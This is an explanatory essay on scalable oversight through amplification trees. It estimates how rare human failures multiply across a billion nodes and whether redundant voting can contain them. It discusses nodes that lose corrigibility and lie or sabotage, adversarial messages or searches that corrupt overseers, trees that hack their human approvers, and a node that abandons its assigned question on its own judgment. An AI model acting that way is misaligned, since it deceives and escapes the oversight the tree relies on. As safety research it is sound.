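# Rare Human Failures in Very Large Amplification Trees

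## Amplification trees and the ways a human inside one can fail

An amplification tree is a way to answer questions that are too hard for one person. The person splits the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of themselves, and combines the answers. Each copy may split its own question in the same way. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work no single human can check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it in blog posts from 2016 onward. He hoped that such a tree could extend a careful human's judgment to questions far beyond that human's ability, and that its answers could then be used to train a powerful AI. But a useful tree may contain a billion copies, so even a person who almost never fails will probably fail in at least one of them.

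### One question, split twice

Suppose the question is whether to repair a twelve-year-old car or buy a newer used one. The person at the top asks what it will cost to keep this car on the road for three more years, what a comparable used car would cost over the same period, and how much trouble a breakdown would cause. A copy of the same person receives the first subquestion and nothing else. This copy doesn't know repair prices offhand and asks three further copies one question each: which parts of this model tend to fail after 200,000 kilometres, what a mechanic charges for a new timing belt, and whether rust will make the car fail its next inspection. They answer directly, and the copy who asked them combines their answers into a single figure, say 2,900 euros, and sends it to the top.

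The person at the top never hears about the timing belt, and the copy pricing the timing belt doesn't know that anyone is thinking of buying a car. Nobody has to hold the whole problem in mind, so a tree could handle problems too big for any one person. For the same reason, nobody is well placed to notice when a figure from below is wrong.

The *overseer* is the human whom the tree copies. Each copy working on one question is a *node*, and the top node, which gives the final answer, is the *root*.

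In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted 29 January 2016), Christiano describes the limit of the process. He imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another, without end. The name HCH is also recursive, since it stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

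The question of where the recursion stops came up immediately in the comments. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, nobody ever does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can handle alone and split only the rest, so that the questions keep shrinking until none are left. cousin_it raised a worse possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A population of Hughs all returning that message would satisfy the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that unless the recursion ends, a whole class of behaviours fits the definition, and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

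A limit on depth removes this trouble. Let T₀ be the overseer answering alone, and let Tₙ be the overseer answering with the right to put ten subquestions to Tₙ₋₁. The *standard tree*, the running example from here on, is T₉ with every subquestion used: ten subquestions per question and nine levels below the root. It contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

questions. Nine tenths of them sit on the bottom level, where the overseer answers without help.

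Cousin_it asked Christiano what an amplification tree could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each, which comes to about three million years of one person's thought. Christiano guessed that it could do roughly the equivalent of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass along pointers to material. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also less optimistic, because one day isn't enough for anybody to become fluent in calculus.

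### How a model takes the person's place

The consultations in the tree are calls to a machine-learning model that has learned to answer as the overseer would, and real humans answer only a sample of questions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, OpenAI, October 2018) is the standard account of the training, which alternates between two operations. In *amplification*, a human works on a question with several copies of the current model as helpers, and this team does better than the model would alone. In *distillation*, the model learns to produce the team's answer directly. Copies of the improved model then become the helpers for the next round. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme calls this cycle iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

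In the 2018 paper four processes run side by side:

1. The human takes a question, puts a subquestion to the model, reads the reply, and after a fixed number of such exchanges writes an answer. The system records every decision the human made.
2. A second model, the "human predictor", learns from these records to choose subquestions and write answers as the human does.
3. The predictor takes the human's seat and, with copies of the first model as helpers, answers a stream of further questions.
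4. The first model learns to give those answers in one step, with no subquestions.

The first model initially answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the human can answer unaided. Once it copies those answers, it can help the human with questions that need one more level of splitting, and the process repeats with harder questions. With perfect imitation, each round would add one level to the tree. A model of the unaided human is T₀, and nine further rounds would give T₉.

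Each round builds at most one level of splitting, however, and the finished model needn't contain anything shaped like a tree; it may reason quite differently. For such a model, 1.1 billion is the number of consultations its answer is supposed to stand in for. If someone ran the full tree with the predictor at every node, 1.1 billion would be the number of model calls.

The human's share of the work is small by comparison. To train on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, Christiano and colleagues needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples. However, the "human" in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm, because a real person would have introduced complications that OpenAI said, in its post on the work, it was leaving for later. The results show that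 the loop can run stably, but they don't show how a real person's lapses would affect it.

Those lapses matter because of what the model learns from them. Suppose the overseer fails on one question in a million and answers a sample of 50,000. The sample has about a 5 percent chance of containing even one failure, so the model will most likely never see one. That is good if the failure was a passing lapse, since the model has nothing to copy. It is much less reassuring if the question itself causes the overseer to fail. The model has learned the overseer's habits of thought from the other answers, and the more faithfully it copies them, the more likely it is to fail on the same question.

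An amplification tree can also fail because its model copies the human imperfectly. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that imitation reaches HCH only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), raises a related problem: an AI that must clear its plans with a human would need billions or trillions of evaluations. People could not supply nearly that many, so a learned substitute has to make them, and Byrnes asks what happens when its judgments differ from the person's. He considers this line of research a dead end.

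Christiano never meant the scheme to rely on imitation alone. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable statement of his views, lists the imitation-only reading as a common misconception. The full proposal adds training on rewards, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and random audits of each new model by the stronger team that trained it. A count of failures in the tree alone therefore describes the scheme without these protections.

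Amplification seems to have faded as a separate research programme by 2026. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) both list it among the known approaches to scalable oversight but work on other methods. Recursive language models use a similar tree structure, handing subproblems to fresh model calls, but their trees are still shallow. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports results at one level of recursion, with about 500 sub-calls per correct run for one model on one benchmark, and *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) found that accuracy dropped at two levels.

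### Mistakes, misleading questions and lost cooperation

A node can fail in several ways, some much more serious than others. The mildest is an ordinary mistake. For example, the copy pricing the timing belt reads 410 euros as 140, and the repair estimate comes out too low.

A question can also mislead the person answering it. A conscientious person asked why this model's gearbox always fails early may look for reasons without checking that it does. Questions deep in a large tree could be much stranger, and might include long arguments with a flaw that the particular overseer answering them can't see. A misled overseer is still trying to help, but does it badly.

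The worst failure is a node that stops cooperating. It may lie to the copy who asked the question, sabotage the work, or write an answer meant to make its reader stop cooperating too. Christiano calls what this node has lost *corrigibility*. He uses the term more broadly than most other writers, who often mean by it that a machine doesn't resist being switched off. In *Corrigibility*, posted on 10 June 2017, he calls an agent corrigible if it helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify what they want, helps them gain resources and stay in control of them, and makes sure that their AI systems continue to do all this. For a node that only exchanges messages, this means being honest, offering information the asker needs, and following instructions.

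Christiano treats a loss of corrigibility differently from an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong price, even though both can ruin an answer. His reason is that corrigibility repairs itself. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants can still work out that the overseer would like the error fixed, so it helps to fix it. He compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. Ordinary mistakes and misunderstandings get corrected in this way, but a system that has lost corrigibility no longer has this tendency to correct itself.

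The counting argument against large trees depends on treating failures as discrete events, because only discrete events have a rate per question. Christiano thinks this treatment is possible because small errors tend to shrink, though he called the reasoning "not quite right and not at all formal". If corrigibility instead came in degrees and declined slightly with each handover, a tree could go badly wrong without any single node that an inspector would mark as failed.

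Groups can go wrong in a similar way even when every member means well. In an example from Zhu's FAQ, an operator wants more revenue from YouTube. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal, and another group competently raises it by counting every view three times. No individual was misled by a trick question or turned against the operator. Making individual nodes behave better would not obviously prevent this kind of failure, and counting failed nodes would miss it.

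### Chance failures and input-driven failures

The three kinds of failure describe what a node does wrong, but whether copies can rescue one another depends more on what caused the failure. Christiano gives an example of each of two causes. On one day in a million, he supposes, an irresistible urge to watch the world burn might seize him. Because nothing in the question caused the urge, a second copy of him with the same question would almost certainly carry on as usual. This is a *chance failure*. But a clever argument might also persuade him that he ought to sabotage the collaboration, and ten copies of him shown that argument would all become saboteurs. This is an *input-driven failure*, and the message that produces it is a *failure input*.

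Christiano calls such a message an "attack", though no attacker is necessary. An honest node may write a failure input while splitting a reasonable question. "Failure input", as used here, also includes a message that only draws out a bad answer.

Any of the three kinds of failure can be chance or input-driven. For example, misreading 410 as 140 and always getting a particular statistical puzzle wrong are both ordinary mistakes, but the first is a chance failure and the second is input-driven. Chance failures require copies to differ in some way, such as in mood or, for a language model, in the randomness used to pick words. Identical copies in identical circumstances would all do the same thing, so if one failed, they all would.

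For a question q, let f(q) be the probability that a copy of the overseer fails on it. The *per-question failure rate*, p, is the average of f(q) over the questions in the tree. Suppose p is one in a million. If f(q) is one in a million for every question, all failures are chance failures. If f(q) is 1 for one question in a million and 0 for the rest, all failures are input-driven. Most real cases would fall somewhere between, with some questions on which, say, a third of the copies fail.

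We can tell these worlds apart by giving fresh copies a question that one copy failed, but not by putting each question to a single copy and counting the bad answers. In the first world, the fresh copies get it right, and combining several copies, which Christiano calls *reliability amplification*, can make the group much safer than any one member. In the second, they all fail together, and the only remedies are to keep the question from reaching a node, which is the aim of what he calls *security amplification*, or to catch the bad answer afterwards.

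## The case that huge trees will meet rare failure inputs

An overseer who failed on only one question in a million would be an extraordinarily reliable person. In the standard tree, with its 1.1 billion questions, that person would still fail about 1,100 times. The argument against very large trees starts from this multiplication. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. A tree has to be very large to answer questions far beyond any one person.
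2. Some messages would make the overseer fail, however carefully we choose the overseer.
3. A large tree asks questions that nobody has asked before, so the overseer's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence about how often such messages will turn up.
4. A node usually has to read a message before it can tell that the message is dangerous.
5. So unless the per-question failure rate is far below one divided by the number of questions, at least one node will probably fail.
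6. A failed node may lie, or write messages that make other nodes fail, so a single failure can ruin the final answer.

Step 5 is arithmetic once we have a value for p. Steps 2 and 3 give the reasons for thinking that p isn't negligible, and those reasons are much harder to check. Step 6 doesn't follow from the others and needs separate support.

### How low the failure rate has to be

Let N be the number of questions in the tree. A node avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so if nodes fail independently of one another, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

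1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So (1 − p)^N, which equals e^(N ln(1 − p)), is very close to e^(−pN), and the chance of at least one failure is about

1 − e^(−pN).

The product pN is also the expected number of failures. For the standard tree the formula gives:

| Per-question failure rate (p) | Expected failures (pN) | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
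| 10⁻⁶ | 1,111 | practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 11 | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 | 67% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.11 | 11% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0011 | 0.1% |

The change from safe to unsafe is fairly abrupt. At a failure rate of one in 110 billion, the standard tree has a 1 percent chance of containing a failure, and at one in 240 million it has a 99 percent chance. The argument is therefore a reason to worry only if p is not far below 1/N. Someone who thinks a careful overseer fails once in a trillion questions can accept the arithmetic and still not worry about this tree.

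A bigger tree might still be a concern. Each further level multiplies the number of questions by about ten, so three more levels cancel a thousandfold improvement in the overseer. With twelve levels below the root instead of nine, an overseer who fails once in a trillion questions again has a 67 percent chance of failing at least once.

Nodes in a real tree wouldn't fail independently, since a strange question tends to lead to strange subquestions and failures may come in clumps. The expected number of failures is still pN, because expectations add even when events are related, but the chance of at least one failure is lower. If failures always came in clumps of a hundred, a rate of 10⁻⁹ would produce a failure in only about 1 percent of standard trees, compared with 67 percent if failures were independent. At 10⁻⁶ the clumping would hardly matter, because the tree would still contain eleven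 clumps on average. The chance of any failure can't exceed pN however the failures are related, so showing that pN is tiny would fully answer the argument.

Nobody knows p, and putting the average of one's guesses into the formula overstates the chance of a failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that p is 10⁻⁶ and a 90 percent chance that it is 10⁻¹². A failure is almost certain if p is 10⁻⁶ and very unlikely if it is 10⁻¹², so this person should put the chance of a failure at about 10 percent. The average p is about 10⁻⁷, and using that in the formula would make a failure almost certain.

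The formula doesn't distinguish chance failures from input-driven ones, but the rest of the case is about failure inputs.

### Three kinds of dangerous question

In *HCH and Adversarial Questions* (2022), David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student, describes one sort of failure input. He calls a question adversarial if it changes the overseer's goals so much that the overseer stops answering in good faith, and he describes three classes of such questions.

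The most familiar class is the ideological argument that convinces people, whether or not it is sound. Political movements of the last century led people to abandon their earlier goals and take up demanding new ones, often including the duty to convert others. Udell takes this as proof that text and speech can do this to some people. He doubts it would happen often in a tree, because its builders would pick someone who isn't susceptible to bad arguments, tell them to be on guard, and train the model only on how they think while doing research. Manifestos have converted people, and Udell doesn't rule out that a 280-character message could, but he finds that much harder to imagine.

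A commenter on the essay replied that the first 280 characters only have to prompt the reader to ask further questions, whose answers continue the conversion. The commenter also pointed out that the "human" in a practical system would more likely be a group of researchers with software and outside advice than one person. Udell agreed that a group with rules and tools might be harder to convert.

Udell worries more about credible threats. Suppose that a node runs an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, to check whether its models of the world have any bad consequences. The program returns a proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of the overseer unless he acts in a certain way. He looks for a mistake and can't find one. Being level-headed doesn't protect him, because by assumption the proof is valid. Since nobody has ever met a convincing argument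 of this kind, Udell infers that they are uncommon among the ideas people have already explored, but he thinks that some may well exist elsewhere.

His third class generalizes these two to anything that an unconstrained search over possible messages or computations might find. Nearly all strings of 280 characters are nonsense, and most of the rest express ideas no human has ever had. Some strings might change a reader's goals without making any argument, as a pattern of flashing lights can set off a seizure. Udell finds this plausible because the brain didn't evolve to be secure and because people have explored only a tiny part of the space of ideas. He thinks it would be remarkable if we had already found the most powerful messages.

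I find it hard to disagree that such messages exist, but their existence tells us almost nothing about p.

With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰¹ strings of 280 characters. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them could corrupt the overseer, there would still be about 10³⁰¹ dangerous strings. Yet a standard tree that drew its billion questions at random would have only about a 10⁻⁹¹ chance of drawing one. A tree doesn't choose its questions at random, so its risk depends on how the process that writes them is related to the dangerous strings. Udell's argument from the size of the space doesn't establish that relationship.

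His classes also assume that a node which abandons its question has turned against the people it serves. The commenter who raised the point about 280 characters disputed this with a contrived case. An overseer is asked for the capital of France and knows that answering "42" will save the world, while any other answer will doom it. A well-meaning overseer answers "42". More realistically, the users may have asked the wrong question, and answering a better one would help them a thousand times more. Udell replied that the first such system could be a meek research assistant that works on whatever people ask. The commenter had seen no argument that imitating a human would produce a meek assistant, and noted that humans aren't always meek. If the commenter is right, some departures from the task wouldn't be rare accidents, because nearly every copy in the same position would make them.

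Udell himself concludes that adversarial questions are a tractable problem. He expects rules for the overseer, short messages and monitoring to contain them together, though this would require more computation and mean refusing some questions. Another commenter thought he was overselling these remedies.

### Accidents and searches

An overseer can meet a failure input by accident, or because some process has searched for one. Udell compares a person who reads library books at random with a person who reads books recommended by someone trying to convert them. After the same number of books, the second person is much more likely to have converted.

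Searching can greatly increase the chance that a node reads a failure input. Suppose that one message in a trillion would corrupt the overseer. A node that reads one random message has a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure. Suppose the node instead runs a program that examines a trillion random messages and returns the one most likely to change the reader's mind. The node still reads only one message, but there is a 63 percent chance that the trillion include at least one failure input, and the program favours such messages because they change the reader's mind. A search has this effect only if it favours failure inputs. A program that looks for the cheapest used car within fifty kilometres can examine many advertisements without adding to the risk.

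Even if dangerous searches are rare, they could account for nearly all the risk. Suppose accidents cause a failure once in a trillion questions, one node in a hundred million runs a dangerous search, and half of those nodes fail. On average, a standard tree would then contain about eleven dangerous searches, which would cause five or six failures, while accidents would cause about a thousandth of one failure.

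This is why Udell would forbid the overseer to run unconstrained searches. People have produced few texts that corrupt their readers, which he takes as evidence that ordinary human thought is inefficient at finding them. He also reports Christiano's intuition that deliberate safeguards should use computing power more efficiently than dangers the tree meets by accident, and so should stay ahead of them as the tree grows. This intuition is much less reassuring if something is deliberately looking for the dangers.

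A commenter on the essay also questioned whether inputs found by search are the right ones to worry about, and suggested thinking about attractors, patterns of behaviour that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A brainwashing light pattern makes a poor attractor, because a slight error in copying it would destroy the effect. A better candidate would resemble an extreme form of ordinary human nature, and people could drift into it without any adversary. Udell said that this changed his mind considerably, since he had been picturing the light pattern and its equivalents in text. On this view, banning strange searches would remove the most exotic inputs but leave the more familiar ones.

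The search could also happen outside the tree. The commenter who thought Udell was overselling his remedies asked about rival AI systems, which could search for an innocuous-looking message that leads some node to write a dangerous question while working on it. The tree could then fail even if it followed its own ban on strange searches. Udell answered that he had assumed no AI-assisted adversaries could reach the tree, and hadn't expected it to withstand them. His optimism therefore applies to a fairly isolated tree, not to one that reads documents from outside.

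Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI safety, had pressed Christiano on adversaries in an earlier exchange. Christiano said he would be happy with a system that could withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power allows, since a much smarter one could always break in physically. Wei couldn't see how this made the problem easier. The two ways he knew to secure a computer system were to prove it secure and to find its weaknesses before the adversary does. It seemed very hard to define "no smarter than the best available AI" precisely enough for a proof. And if a team searched for weaknesses, an adversary with different abilities might find ones the team couldn't.

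Christiano replied that he had no solution "or anything close", only a plausible approach. He accepted that there may be inputs on which the system always fails. His aim was a system that does well, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is "sufficiently easy to sample from", meaning that generating examples doesn't take too much work. He proposed to make the "density of bad inputs" precise by measuring how hard it is to find one. This is a better quantity to argue about than the number of dangerous strings, because it allows for 10³⁰¹ of them, provided that finding one takes more work than the tree or its adversaries can do.

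### When the tree itself is the search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI risk, raised a more basic objection in 2018. He didn't think a tree of well-meaning people would necessarily be well-meaning as a whole. If good people carry out the steps of a computer program that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on what the program does.

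As a test case, Yudkowsky imagined copies that each work for at most a day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He couldn't see how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives, unless they were in effect running by hand an advanced AI that they didn't understand. In that case, nobody in the tree could tell whether the work served a good purpose. He allowed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease this difficulty, but he understood Christiano's plan to rely on one-day workers who would at first be even less capable than an average person.

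An amplification tree might become clever by being so large that it amounts to an evolutionary search for whatever the people inside it approve of. Yudkowsky wrote that he would "by default expect it to hack" those people, "who are not secure systems". The search would find the outputs that win the most approval, and because humans are limited, those outputs may be manipulative.

Christiano agreed with a good part of this. He wrote that well-meaning agents can carry out a search that works against their interests, and then "we're back to square one". Amplification works only if it can make the system more capable without that kind of optimization. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents free of harmful pressures, combine them in ways that add no new ones, and repeat. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether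 hard thinking can be broken into parts, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments.

If Yudkowsky is right, the table of failure rates is too optimistic for large trees because it holds p fixed while N grows. In a tree that works as a search, adding nodes strengthens the search, so p rises with N, and a low failure rate in a small tree is poor evidence about a large one. But his objection depends on the tree selecting outputs for their effect on the reader, and the nodes that price a timing belt and check for rust don't do this.

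It is less clear whether a tree could avoid such selection entirely. Suppose that every node asks ten copies for arguments and passes up the most convincing one. This is sensible for each node, and no node reads more than ten arguments. But if all the copies rank arguments in the same way, the root receives the most convincing of the billion arguments written on the bottom level. If each of those arguments has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a failure input that convinces everyone who reads it, the root has a 63 percent chance of receiving one. Christiano's condition therefore restricts how nodes may combine the answers they receive, as well as ruling out deliberate searches by single nodes.

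### One failure and the final answer

Without such a mechanism, the counting argument doesn't show that the final answer will be wrong. At a failure rate of one in a million, most of the standard tree's 1,100 failures are far from the root, with about 1,000 on the bottom level, 100 on the level above, and ten on the next. If every node is equally likely to fail, there is an 89 percent chance of no failures at the root or on the first five levels below it. In that case, every bad answer must pass through at least six other nodes before it can affect the final answer.

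Some bad answers would not affect the final answer. A wrong price for a timing belt may change the repair estimate by a few hundred euros without changing the decision about the car. A bad answer from a node that has stopped cooperating is more likely to be passed on, since the node can choose one that its reader is likely to believe. The formula counts each as one failure. To calculate the chance of a wrong final answer, we would also need the pass-on probability, s, for each kind of failure.

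## The case that redundant copies can outvote failures

A bad answer does no harm if the tree discards it before anyone uses it. The tree can do this by putting each question to several copies of the overseer and letting them vote. If each copy fails once in a million questions and the copies fail independently, two out of three will almost never fail on the same question. Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of building reliable machines from unreliable parts this way, and Christiano hoped that reliability amplification could do the same for a large deliberation.

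### Three copies and a vote

Christiano set out his scheme in October 2016. In his model, a copy is sound on every question with probability 1 − e, and with probability e it is a saboteur. The model therefore covers only chance failures. A commenter found this puzzling, since a copy would presumably stop cooperating because of something it had read. The scheme depends heavily on whether copies of one person fail independently, but assuming they do makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

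For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three copies and give them the same question.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Ask each copy which of the three proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are sound, the group does something sound. If two or three are saboteurs, the group fails, but the chance of this is only about 3e². The chance of exactly one saboteur is about 3e. In that case, choosing among the three proposals at random would pick the saboteur's a third of the time, so the group would fail at rate e, just like a single copy. The vote helps only to the extent that the two sound copies can recognize a good proposal.

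Suppose they always can. The group then fails only if at least two copies fail, which has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

At a failure rate of one in a million, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹². The expected number of failures in the standard tree drops from about 1,100 to 0.003 if failures are independent and the votes are counted correctly. More copies reduce it further. The table shows the overseer failure rates at which the standard tree has a 1 percent chance of containing a failed group.

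| Copies per question | Chance that a majority fails | Overseer may fail once in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e | 110 billion questions |
| 3 | about 3e² | 580,000 questions |
| 5 | about 10e³ | 10,000 questions |
| 7 | about 35e⁴ | 1,400 questions |

Asking a person about 4,200 questions is a feasible test, and no failures would be good evidence that they fail less than once in 1,400 questions, but nobody could test for a failure rate below one in 110 billion.

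Sound copies may not be such good judges, however. Christiano thought any real advantage over chance would be enough, because the vote can be repeated, with groups of three replacing single copies. This is right in principle but can take a huge number of copies. Suppose a lone saboteur gets its way a quarter of the time, rather than the third expected by chance. Each round of voting then reduces the failure rate by only a quarter. Getting from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² would take about 48 rounds and, since each round triples the number of copies, about 8 × 10²² copies per question. With perfect recognition, three copies would achieve nearly the same reduction.

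A sequence of decisions is harder to protect with redundant copies. Suppose three copies are deciding how to split the question about the car. One wants to compare yearly costs, another wants to know how likely a breakdown is, and the third wants to first find out how far the owner drives. All three plans are good, and the vote happens to pick the third. When the answer comes back (9,000 kilometres a year), only the copy who proposed this plan knows what the next question was going to be. If that copy fails now, the other two can't take over, so the group is no more reliable than a single copy.

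The copies therefore have to agree on the plan behind the next action as well as the action itself. Christiano's condition is that they can work out a shared version of the plan that is good enough for the others to continue if one fails. He would also accept plans shared by two copies, if the third could arbitrate when they later disagreed. Every node that splits its question needs something like this, because it has to choose subquestions first and interpret the replies later.

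Christiano put the approval vote into the code for ALBA, his training scheme at the time. He then moved one item on his list of open problems from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

### Growth against repair

Voting has to remove errors at least as fast as splitting questions multiplies them. If a good answer requires ten good subanswers, and each is bad with probability e, the chance that at least one is bad is about 10e. Without any correction, a model that starts with one bad answer in a million would be wrong most of the time after six or seven rounds. Christiano therefore thought reliability amplification was completely necessary for a scheme based on imitation. Rare failures do less harm when training uses rewards. An overseer who fails 1 percent of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, so the system still learns to avoid very bad actions.

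Now let three copies vote, each with its own ten subanswers. Each copy is wrong with probability of about 10e, so the group is wrong with probability of about

3(10e)² = 300e².

This is lower than e only if e is below 1/300 (about 1/284 without the approximations). If a model starts with one bad answer in 1,000, successive rounds of splitting and voting reduce its failure rate to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, then 3 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹. If it starts with one in 200, its failure rate rises to 0.7 percent, then 1.3 percent, then 4 percent.

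The limit depends on how fragile the answers are and how many copies vote. If an answer needs twenty good subanswers instead of ten, the limit falls to 1/1,200. With ten subanswers and five voting copies instead of three, it rises to about 1/100. With ten subanswers and three copies, it is about 1/75 if only half of bad subanswers corrupt the node that receives them (a pass-on probability s of ½).

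This calculation leaves out the failures that a node adds on its own. If the overseer fails with probability p even when all ten subanswers are good, the group's failure rate after each round is about 3(10e + p)². When p is one in a million, the rate settles just above 3 × 10⁻¹², no matter how many levels the tree has. It settles at a low value for any p below about 1/120. So if copies failed independently and always recognized good answers, an overseer who failed once in 200 questions could support a tree of any depth.

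The phrase "each with its own ten subanswers" matters because one bad reply can mislead all three copies if they read the same ten. The vote then corrects only the failures that the copies add themselves. A standard tree with shared replies needs about 3.3 billion calls to the model. At a failure rate of one in a million, it still has a 0.3 percent chance of containing a failed group, and any such group might ruin the final answer. If every copy gets its own subtree, the root fails only about three times in a trillion, but the number of copies triples at every level, and the tree needs about 61 trillion calls.

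Training can avoid most of that work, because the trained model replaces the whole subtree and each answer in the next round needs only three copies with ten fresh calls each. But all the calls go to the same model, so they share any errors it has learned.

Voting also makes a system less capable, because copies that argue about one another's proposals have less time for the question. Suppose that one round of splitting adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while one round of voting takes away Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for coming out ahead on both is

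Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

With ten necessary subanswers, R′ is 10. If voting reduces failures by only a quarter, R is 4/3, and it takes eight rounds of voting to offset one split. Each split must then add more capability than eight votes take away. If sound copies always recognize good answers, this condition is much easier to meet, because R is about 1/(3e) and grows as failures become rarer. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

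### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The theory behind this hope dates from January 1952, when the mathematician John von Neumann gave the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He asked whether a machine could compute reliably if each of its parts sometimes gave the wrong output at random.

His basic part is a gate with three inputs, each of them 0 or 1, which outputs the value that most of its inputs have. Suppose that the gate itself errs with probability g. Suppose also that its inputs ought to agree, but each is wrong with probability a, independently of the others. At least two inputs are wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³, the same expression as for three copies of the overseer. The gate's own noise turns some right outputs into wrong ones and some wrong ones into right ones, so the output is wrong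 with probability

g + (1 − 2g)(3a² − 2a³).

Whether a message survives many layers of such gates depends on g. If each input is only slightly better than a coin toss, with error probability a = ½ − d for some small d, a majority of them is wrong with probability ½ − 1.5d + 2d³. The vote therefore multiplies the advantage over a coin toss, d, by about 1.5, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2g. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2g) is more than 1, which means g must be below 1/6.

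Below this threshold, repeated voting brings the error rate to

½(1 − √((1 − 6g)/(1 − 2g))),

which is roughly g + 3g² when g is small. Gates that err 1 percent of the time hold the error at about 1.03 percent, and gates that err 8 percent of the time hold it at about 11 percent. At or above 1/6, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the message fades into a coin toss.

Preserving a message is easier than computing with it. A gate that combines the results of different calculations can go wrong whenever any one of them is wrong, so errors add up as they do in an amplification tree. Von Neumann's solution was to follow each step of computation with a vote among three separate copies of the result, which brings the error back down. His proof requires gates that err less than 0.73 percent of the time. Each extra step in the longest chain also roughly tripled the number of gates, as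 separate subtrees do in an amplification tree, and von Neumann called the procedure "impractical".

A single vote at the end would not be enough, though it would require far fewer steps. With a failure rate of one in a million, each of three complete standard trees would contain about 1,100 failures. If any failure can spoil the result, all three trees are probably wrong before the vote. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a proposal for organizing populations of small language models, likewise says that von Neumann's repeated corrections achieve something that a single vote can't.

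Von Neumann also pointed out that no matter how such gates are arranged, the machine can't be more reliable than the gate that produces its final output. He got around this limit by replacing each single output with a bundle of many wires, a technique he called multiplexing. Each bundle carries one message, which counts as 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1. Correcting stages take majority votes among groups of three wires and shuffle the wires so that those with a common origin don't meet again at the next vote. With enough wires, the chance that a bundle carries the wrong message can be made as small as anyone likes, even though individual wires still fail.

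An amplification tree can get around part of this limit more easily, because ordinary software can count votes and almost never miscounts. This works only when the votes are in a form that software can count. If the three answers are paragraphs of prose and one copy of the overseer has to decide which two agree, that copy fails as often as any other. The standard tree would then contain about 1,100 failed counts, and voting would not help. In Christiano's version, each copy judges the proposals itself, and a program only adds up the approvals.

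*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses majority votes among three language-model agents and sets the failure rate of the vote itself at one in 1,000. That rate may be harmless in a single vote, but in the standard tree it would mean over a million failed counts.

Later work showed that the threshold of 1/6 applies beyond von Neumann's design. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, gave the first proof that too much noise makes reliable computation impossible, using an information-theoretic argument that applies to any type of gate. For gates with three inputs, his limit was 1/3. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, lowered it to exactly 1/6. Their result is about formulas, which are tree-shaped circuits in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate. Trees of three-input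 gates can compute every function reliably if and only if the noise is below 1/6.

The positive half of Hajek and Weller's result assumes that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability. If the designer knows only an upper bound on that probability, the proven safe level is about 8.4 percent, which Pippenger had established earlier. An overseer's failure rate would hardly be constant from question to question, so the 8.4 percent figure is the better comparison.

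The threshold also depends on how many inputs each gate has. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) gives a formula for the exact threshold for every odd number of inputs. By that formula, it is about 23 percent for five inputs and 32 percent for eleven. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) puts the threshold at about 8.9 percent for one common gate with two inputs. Evans and Schulman explain that "reliable" in these theorems means only that the output is right more than half the time, by some fixed margin, on every input.

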